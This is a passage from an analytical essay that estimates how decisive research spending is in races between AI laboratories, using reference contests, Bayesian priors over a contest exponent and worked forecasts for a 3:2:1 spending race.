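An unexpected result would change the estimate of r more than an expected one. The probability that r is 2 or more falls from 21% to 6% if the smallest spender wins, but rises only to 30% if the largest wins. After a win by the smallest spender, the forecast chances of winning another race with the same spending would be 44%, 33% and 23%, from the largest spender to the smallest.

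This calculation assumes that the laboratories were equally capable apart from their spending. If the smallest laboratory won because it had a better team, the result is better evidence about its advantage weight than about r. That laboratory will probably do well again, so several wins by it are not independent evidence. Investors' preference for likely winners would also bias the estimate of r upwards.

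A useful record would state the contest and the test of success before the result is known, and include each laboratory's research spending up to that point. Relative spending would also need to change over time, because a laboratory that always spends the most and always wins could be winning because of its spending or because of some other lasting advantage. Even with such a record, it would take a long time to narrow the range of estimates much, because there are only a handful of model generations each year and 40 contests can leave a standard error above 0.6.

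The exponent r may change during the race. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right about the atomic bomb, spending becomes more decisive once researchers know what remains to be done. Early victories by small laboratories would then be weak evidence about the final stage. A forecaster could allow for this by giving old results less weight and moving some probability to higher values of r when laboratories begin to predict their progress accurately.

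### Is AI too different?

The main objection to these comparisons is that no past contest resembles AI development closely enough. AI systems can help build their successors in a way that footballers, lawyers and soldiers can't. In Gan's calibration, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the end of the 18-month takeoff period as at the start. The leader takes about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale, so a laboratory on the same path but three months behind would be only halfway up when the leader finished.

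A small lead in spending could decide such a race if the gap in capability lets the leader shut out its rivals. Gan assumes a much weaker effect, in which a three-month lead multiplies the odds of winning the commercial prize by only about 1.25. The payroll and Navy data don't show which assumption is better, because none of those contests had comparable feedback.

Any forecast of an AI race needs some value of r, and a forecaster who rejects every reference domain has to assume one without data. Doubts about the comparison can go into the prior as a sixth column, "none of these". If that column has a weight of 30% and gives the five values of r equal probability, the probability that r is 2 or more rises from 21% to 27%, and the forecast for the 3:2:1 race moves only from 49%, 32% and 19% to 51%, 31% and 18%.

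Someone who expects feedback to make spending highly decisive can put the whole 30% on r = 4 instead. The forecast is then 59%, 27% and 14%. This is a much bigger change, but it depends on that specific claim about feedback. Rapid copying or an unpredictable final breakthrough would also make AI unlike most past contests, but would make spending less decisive, so AI's novelty alone is not a reason to expect a high exponent.
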